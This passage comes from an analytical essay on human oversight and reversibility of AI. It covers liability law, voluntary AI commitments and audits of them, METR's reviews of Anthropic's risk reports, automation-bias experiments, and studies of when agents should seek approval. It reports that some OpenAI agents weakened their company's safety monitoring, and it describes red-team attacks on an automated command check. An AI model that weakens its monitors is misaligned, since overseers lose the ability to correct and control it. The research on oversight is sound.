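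Private plaintiffs can sue under this California law only if they have lost money or property themselves. According to *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026), the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But halting a whole industry's research would be a drastic remedy for an unfair competition claim, and a judge might well leave that choice to legislators.

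### Reasonable care and contracts

Other plaintiffs do allege negligence. McGuireWoods (2025) describes claims that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care when ChatGPT responded to a suicidal user, and failed to warn of ChatGPT's limitations. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that the company acknowledged that her report about a dangerous user was serious but did not follow up.

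To win such a case, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and so caused her harm. AI principles are relevant to the second point. If the OECD, UNESCO and most of an industry recommend a way to override a faulty system, a company without one will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to have one.

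The company could answer that most of its competitors had no override either, which would help but might not be enough. In 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*, a US appeals court decided for itself what care required. It held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug owners supplied them.

The defence has a better argument about a company's internal rules. If courts treated every voluntary rule as the legal minimum, a company that required two reviewers could be liable for using one, while a competitor with no written rule would not be. US courts therefore often admit a company's own policies as evidence of reasonable care without treating them as the legal standard.

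Legislators can also reward companies for following a framework. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

Contracts are more straightforward. A city that buys software to sort benefit claims can require that an official be able to overturn every result, and withhold payment or cancel if the software doesn't allow it. A group of public buyers supported by the Commission has published model clauses for such contracts, including on human oversight. The clauses are voluntary, but they bind the supplier once both sides sign. A claimant whose benefits the software stops usually can't sue under the contract, because only the city and the supplier are parties to it, and the city may be reluctant to enforce it against a supplier it depends on.

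### Has human oversight become customary law?

Customary international law can bind states to rules they never signed. It arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice held in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969) that the practice must be "extensive and virtually uniform". Even a nearly universal practice, such as giving visiting heads of state a red carpet, does not create a legal rule if states follow it only out of habit or courtesy.

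The case for a customary rule on human oversight rests mostly on what states have said. All 193 states that were then members of UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, and the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution encouraging human oversight. No government openly defends leaving important decisions to machines that nobody can overrule. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence that states believe something is legally required, depending on what the resolutions say and how states adopted them.

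That condition is hard to meet here because the texts are explicitly voluntary. A government that votes to "encourage" something has not shown that it feels obliged to do it. The treaty negotiations are stronger evidence against a rule, since governments could have made human review of AI decisions binding but took the requirement out. If they had believed the law already required such review, they would have had little reason to object.

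State practice is not uniform either. EU, Chinese and South Korean law each impose a different duty, and most countries impose none of the three. A rule broad enough to fit all three would require little more than some human involvement. For now, human oversight of AI is not customary law, and reversibility is further from that status because fewer states have mentioned it.

A narrower rule might have a better chance of becoming law. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few states have such weapons, so only a handful would need to follow the rule to establish a consistent practice. But the joint statement is a political commitment, and neither government said that the law required human control.

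## Whether companies and governments follow non-binding principles

Companies can follow principles that no law imposes on them, but outsiders seldom see the records needed to check whether they do. Most studies of AI pledges therefore rely on web pages and companies' own reports. For example, an employer might promise on its careers page that a recruiter reads every rejected application. A visitor to the page can confirm only that the promise exists, while an auditor with access to the software's logs might find that the recruiter opened 60 of last month's 2,000 rejected CVs.

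### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents were too vague or the team found none.

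The average score was 53%. These are the six highest scorers, with Nvidia and Apple for comparison:

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Indicators met on model weight security, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 2 |
| Google | 23 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 2 |
| Amazon | 20 | 1 |
| Meta | 20 | 0 |
| Nvidia | 15 | 0 |
| Apple | 4 | 0 |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so a thief who copies them has the model. The companies scored worst on securing their weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators. The study's abstract gives the average score as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. Only 17% matches the companies' scores, which total eight of a possible 48 points.

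None of the indicators covers a person's power to overrule a system or undo what it has done. The closest one concerns a promise to empower trust and safety teams, the employees who deal with misuse of a product. Wang and colleagues looked for documents showing that such a team had adequate resources or the authority to act, and gave the point only to Google and Inflection.

The scores measure what companies disclose. Anthropic was the only company whose documents mentioned a programme against insider threats, such as an employee who might steal the weights. Another company could score zero because it keeps a better programme secret so as not to help thieves, or get the point for a neglected programme that it describes well on its website. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could weaken it, but they think companies could reveal more, since each of the three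 indicators was met by at least one company.

The scoring was also inconsistent about promises that didn't apply to a company. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking such content, which helped make watermarking the best result, at 92%. But some of the companies that scored zero on securing model weights largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Part of the gap between the two results therefore comes from the scoring.

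Two members of the team scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If each awarded points about as often as the final scores suggest, they would have agreed on about half by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.51, close to Anna and Ben's in the earlier example. The whole team then discussed the disagreements, many of which arose because the commitments were vague about what a company must do, for example to "advance privacy".

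Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge changed what a company does. Suppose ten of the 16 companies paid outsiders to report security flaws in 2024, but eight of them already did so in 2022. At most two could have started because of the pledge, and those two might have started anyway. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, which Wang and colleagues suggest is because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies may have signed because they were already doing much of what it committed them to.

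### Reports that companies write themselves

The commitments of 2023 came with no monitoring system. The G7 tried to avoid this problem with its Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code issued the same year for developers of advanced AI. It asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). In February 2025, the OECD launched the resulting standard set of questions, which companies may choose to answer in public. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) notes that leading AI developers advised on the design.

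The OECD published the first batch of 19 reports that April, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed 20 reports, from organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fujitsu. The first round ended with 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

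When the OECD announced its analysis, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, it said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. This claim relies on what the developers reported about themselves. Many described adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and they may well do a great deal of it. But the analysis covers only organisations that volunteered to report, and a company that tests badly has good reason not to volunteer. The first of the analysis's ten main findings is that companies identify and evaluate risks in very different ways, which also makes their answers hard to compare.

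Reporting may still influence conduct. Participants told the OECD that it had helped them coordinate internally, which is plausible because whoever fills in the form has to ask the security team what it does. The published answers also give employees, journalists and regulators specific claims to check later.

UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation have studied what companies disclose about their use of AI. Very few disclose an external ethics board or an outside audit of their AI systems, a result that Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance* summarises as "independent oversight remains rare". The study covers only disclosure, but oversight itself is probably rare too, since a company that pays for an audit and passes it would normally want people to know.

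### What the reviews of governments measure

UNESCO helps governments assess how ready they are to apply its 2021 Recommendation. The assessment covers five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. By 2025 UNESCO was using it with more than 70 countries. However, a country can be ready to follow a principle without actually following it.

The assessments are not fully independent of the governments they cover. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* reports that UNESCO and India's technology ministry launched the Indian assessment together in 2026, after developing it with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. Working with a ministry gives the assessors better access to officials and documents, but makes it awkward to report that the ministry ignores the principles it endorsed.

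The UN Development Programme (UNDP) also assesses countries' AI readiness. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of its national assessments from 2024 to 2026, with ten more under way. UNDP carried them out partly in response to requests from governments, so countries with no interest in the subject are probably missing.

The OECD's 2023 review of how governments were applying its AI principles covered more than 900 policies in about 70 jurisdictions, all reported by the governments themselves. The "oversight" bodies it described supervise a country's national AI strategy. A country could have an effective body of this kind while its benefits office lets software refuse claims that no official reads.

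None of the three exercises is designed to measure how often officials overrule an AI system. That would require a sample of real decisions. For example, an inspector could take 500 automated refusals from a benefits office and check how many of them officials reopened, how long each review took, and how many refusals they reversed. Without such sampling, readiness assessments are good evidence that governments are setting up institutions and writing policies, but weak evidence about human oversight of individual decisions.

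### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

A company can also change its principles so that it still complies with them. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. It set levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each level with safeguards. If the models reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

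Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had been slow to act on safety.
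- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

An executive also told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", grades its own progress towards them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

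In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the policy change in a list of complaints about the company and objected to the separate, weaker framework it wrote to comply with laws such as California's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. In the exchange, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological misuse and support for California's safety law.

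The critics are right that the promise failed as a commitment. It was meant to hold when stopping became expensive. Anthropic says it met the earlier requirements "at reasonable costs", but it removed the promise before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to be hardest. Still, calling the promise "worthless" goes too far. By Anthropic's account, the old policy led it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic also still slows down at times without the promise. In September 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

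But the filters did not cover some contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This gap was about nine months old when Anthropic presented the filters as a success of its policy in February 2026. The public learned of it in August from one of the risk reports that the revised policy had introduced. The new policy promises less than the old one, but it also led to the disclosure that the company had not fully applied a safeguard.

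A company can easily revise such a policy. Anthropic lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so anyone checking whether the company followed its policy must first establish which version applied at the time.

### What an outside reviewer can add

In the same risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low. In February it had called the risk very low. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed that part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit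 to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reason for the agreement matters because safeguards that make one model safe may also work for the next, while safety that depends on a model lacking certain abilities becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

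METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A study like Wang's, which uses only published documents, could not have found this.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals separately with reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models. It also distinguishes monitoring that works after the event from controls that block an action. Monitoring after the event comes too late if the action cannot be undone. Even for reversible actions, monitoring works only if the monitor stays on, and OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

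In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not verify all its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR says it made minor changes to the review but didn't alter the conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October 2026, five days before that review came out, that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". In the first results, published on 5 November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. This finding concerns whether Anthropic applied its own rule correctly,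 which readers of the public report could hardly have judged for themselves.

Readers can't easily check METR's work either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. The public therefore gets a better-informed judgement than in October, but has to take more of it on trust.

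Cotra has a more basic objection to talk of auditing. She argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. An auditor can check whether a recruiter opened every rejected CV, but two competent reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk of losing control is low.

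### Deadlines in December and January

The White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will soon provide another test. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set dates for four of the accord's goals. All six companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for reviews by company boards.

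These promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023, because a company either will or won't have an auditor by the December deadline. But it will be hard to tell whether the accord was the cause. When Anthropic announced METR's new access, it cited both the accord and a separate promise it had made that September, and METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for much of the past year. A company that had never let in an outside evaluator before the accord would be a better test. The terms of access also matter, because an auditor that sees only documents the company has selected would satisfy the deadline but couldn't find out whether anyone reads the logs.

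## Experiments on human oversight and on undoing AI actions

A recruiter may open every CV that an AI system rejected and still not notice which rejections are wrong. Her employer can use logs to confirm that she opened the CVs, but to measure how many mistakes she catches, it must know beforehand which rejections are wrong. That is usually possible only in an experiment.

### Automation bias

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake that come from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. For example, if the software doesn't flag a forged diploma, a recruiter may never look at it. A commission error is following the system's advice despite evidence against it, as when the recruiter rejects an applicant for lacking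 a licence that appears on page two of the CV.

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He sorted them into three groups:

- 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does
- 14 emphasise human discretion, so that an official can depart from the algorithm's advice
- 7 require "meaningful" human involvement

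He then compared these requirements with published research on how people use algorithms. An agency can get around the first kind of rule by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and they often don't. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

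Under the policies that call for "meaningful" involvement, the overseer is generally supposed to understand the system. But in several experiments, explanations made people trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Part of the difficulty is that the more accurate the software is, the harder it is to improve the results by overruling it. Suppose software sorts 1,000 applicants into interviews and rejections and gets 900 right. A recruiter overturns 60 of its decisions, 20 of them wrong and 40 right. She corrects 20 errors and makes 40 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 120. She would reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the decisions she overturned were wrong, and only one in ten of the software's decisions is wrong.

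Green's second claim is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. If people can't catch an algorithm's errors, requiring human oversight lets an agency adopt a bad algorithm and blame the official who used it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief has acknowledged that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment agency praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that a person would review.

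Green proposes replacing this kind of oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

His first claim has broad support in the research he reviews, though he also cites a contrary case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The second claim needs evidence of what officials would have done without human oversight, but his examples show only that they used it as a defence. Some might have dropped the algorithm, while others might have used it with nobody checking.

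### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), tested oversight on people who hire and lend for a living. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The experiment had three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, then received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to give back.
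2. The team trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models left them out.
3. That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants, 12 times in a row. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did.

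The generic AI strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The team warned its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on that system would not.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, and they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the AI's advice.

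Still, the advice changed whom the professionals chose. Professionals without AI favoured women, other things being equal. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The difference may not matter much to a rejected applicant, because people can ignore most of a machine's advice and still pick up its discriminatory biases.

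EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, summarised the result as showing that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but its support for the second depends on what oversight is compared with. Professionals with the generic AI treated women worse than professionals without AI did, but probably better than the AI would have on its own, because they so often chose the applicant it had graded lower.

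The AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the experiment also gives a reason to doubt that warnings reduce it. Professionals who had read a warning followed their AI as often as those who had read a reassurance. However, no group used the generic AI without a warning, so the warning may have had an effect that the team couldn't measure.

Choosing between two short profiles for a few euros is also much simpler than hiring someone. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals described what the experiment had left out. They said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also rarely learn how their decisions turn out, so it is hard to know whether the AI or the recruiter was right.

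### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer test of human review, with less favorable results. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before running them. Anthropic tested how well people review these commands compared with an automated check that blocks risky commands without asking anyone.

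A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would have run if the tester had approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The published figures allow a fuller comparison:

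| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Used together, the two would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on, refusing about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

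The testers were not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. More seriously, the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would score 100% despite being useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its check would have blocked in the same sessions.

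Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, since it made the automated check the default for many customers a week later. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to keep clicking "OK" will not keep an agent safe. But he points out that the check still misses 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks.

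Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the automated check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement doesn't come only from fitting the check to known examples.

The result is a problem for anyone who treats human oversight as valuable in itself. A company could comply with a rule requiring human approval by using the reviewers who caught 14% of the dangerous commands, but not by using the software that caught 89%. Human approval may have other purposes, such as making someone answerable for the decision, but most of the frameworks rely on it to catch mistakes. An employer could test its recruiters in the same way, by mixing a few rejections it knows to be wrong into the ones they review.

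### Radiologists with AI

People working with AI can also do well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial called MASAI. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to breast screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

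The radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so detecting more cancers didn't lead to more false alarms. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that pools the results of many studies.

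This is strong evidence that AI improved the screening, but it doesn't isolate the effect of oversight. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Some of the gain may have come from the marks and some from giving the riskiest mammograms a second reader.

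Radiologists also made the decisions in both groups. To measure oversight, researchers would have to compare an AI system that a radiologist can overrule with the same system working alone, and MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone. The detection rates don't show how often radiologists rightly or wrongly overruled the AI.

Another trial in the same review, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. This suggests the radiologist added something to the AI, but the margins of error overlap (from no difference to 9% more for the radiologist plus AI, and from 7% fewer to 4% more for AI alone). A second reader also tends to find extra cancers simply by looking again, whether or not she corrects the first reader's mistakes.

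The Swedish result may not carry over to other kinds of work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, the AI points to something in an image that a specialist can also examine. A recruiter can't check an applicant's low score in the same way, because it predicts performance in a job the applicant hasn't started.

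### Five classes of reversibility

If people miss mistakes, a good deal depends on whether anyone can undo them. The European Parliament's 2017 code wanted robots to know which of their actions they could reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose something similar for AI agents, with five classes of action. The examples here are for an agent that handles job applications:

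| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing | Reads a CV | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Edits a private note and keeps the old version | Go ahead, then report it |
| R2, compensable | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Books a room with a €20 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
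| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changes who can open the salary files | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Emails a rejection | Never act alone |

An agent may still carry out an R4 action if a person explicitly authorises it.

Three conditions for exact restoration separate R1 from the higher classes. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent in charge must already have the right to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

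Suppose the agent overwrites a recruiter's interview notes. She can restore them exactly if three conditions hold: the system saved the old notes, she has permission to edit the file, and nobody outside has read the new version. If only the IT department can retrieve the old version, the second condition fails. If the agent has already sent the new version to the applicant, the third fails, and a backup can't undo that. A log that records every change may meet only the first condition.

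#### What the draft labels cover

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The tools came from 20 servers, the programs that make them available:

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
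| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |

Most of the tools change nothing, but 115 of the 203 that do (57%) are in R4. The labels are deliberately cautious, since each tool starts with the class of its broadest possible effect, and specific rules can lower the class for narrower uses. A tool that can delete a whole database could therefore be in R4 even if people mostly use it for something milder.

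The two authors produced the labels as drafts with help from AI, and the check on them was not independent. Sufi, one of the two, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. Only 75 of his ratings (51%) matched the draft. He put 67 tools in a higher class and six in a lower one. The draft had placed 31 of the sampled tools in R1, but he put only two tools in that class.

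Sufi gave nine of the ratings himself, with explanations, and approved the other 139 in batches after an AI system proposed them. Automation bias makes this kind of review unreliable. The AI got at least one rating wrong. It recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it missed an option that lets the tool write to a file. Waghmare and Sufi disclose all this and don't treat the 51% as a measure of accuracy. That figure does show that two people with the same five definitions could easily disagree about what an agent may do without asking.

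### When undoing destroys someone else's work

Even for a simple text file, restoring an old copy isn't always the same as undoing a mistake. Suppose a company keeps its interview questions in a shared document:

1. At 10:00 the agent saves a copy, then wrongly changes the first paragraph.
2. At 10:30 a colleague adds two questions to the third paragraph.
3. At 11:00 the recruiter notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy from 10:00.

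The recruiter has corrected the first paragraph by returning to the last good stage of her work, as users were promised in the 2017 code. But this also erased her colleague's questions, which were half an hour's work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file after an agent's edit. The first restores the old copy even if the file has changed since the edit. The second does so only if the file hasn't changed since. The third, a three-way merge, compares the copy from before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current file. It reverses the agent's changes and keeps the later ones, unless the two overlap.

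| After the agent's edit | Restore the old copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

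Each result was the same in all four versions of the test file. Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work, but the agent's mistake stays until a person corrects it. The tests were small, and no two people edited at the same time.

The same action can also be reversible in one program and not in another. The pair closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox brought back text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting. A label such as "R3" for closing a tab can't capture this, because whether the text comes back depends on the browser and the web page.

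### How often an agent would have to ask

A classification is useful only if people can tolerate the number of approval requests it produces. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two sets of test tasks. In the 1,209 runs where nobody was attacking the agent, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times. That is about 1.6 requests per run, or more than one for every five of the agent's 8,761 steps.

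They compared this with two simpler rules. They also looked at 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, and checked whether each rule would have made the agent stop and ask before taking that action.

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions it would have paused, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
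| Ask before any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes, taking account of earlier steps | 1,904 | 29 |

The reversibility rules look much better than asking before any change, and add only nine requests. However, all 11 extra harmful actions depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. When the pair treated web visits as ordinary reading, the number fell back to 18.

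In these runs, asking for approval based on an action's reversibility also produced about as many requests as asking before every change. One hope for sorting actions this way is that people could ignore the harmless ones and concentrate on the rest, and this result doesn't support that hope. The runs were recordings, so nobody answered the requests. A pause prevents harm only if the person then says no, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment seldom did.

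### What deployed agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined what agents do in ordinary use, which tests with chosen tools and tasks don't show. It analysed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message) that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. Some 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

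The 0.8% is consistent with the finding that 21.5% of tools belong in R4, because it is a share of tool calls rather than of tools. If an agent reads 400 CVs and sends three rejections, 0.7% of its 403 calls are irreversible, but those three are the ones that matter to the applicants. The definitions also differ, because the R4 labels are based on the broadest thing a tool can do.

The share is low partly because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where agents edit the same files repeatedly and programmers usually keep old versions. Claude itself classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Some of the riskier calls may have been tests with no real effect.

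The figures also omit the share of irreversible actions that a person approved beforehand, which matters most for oversight. The 73% covers any sort of human involvement in all kinds of calls. Irreversible calls are so rare that a person could have approved all or none of them and the 73% would hardly change. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for the most complex.

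Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving anything in about 20% of their sessions, and by their 750th session the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and interrupting when needed. That is plausible, but an interruption, unlike approval beforehand, can come after an action that can't be undone. A user can restore a file that an agent has half edited, but can't take back an email it has already sent to a customer. A higher rate of interruptions also doesn't necessarily mean that people prevented more harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow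 or doing too much (17%).

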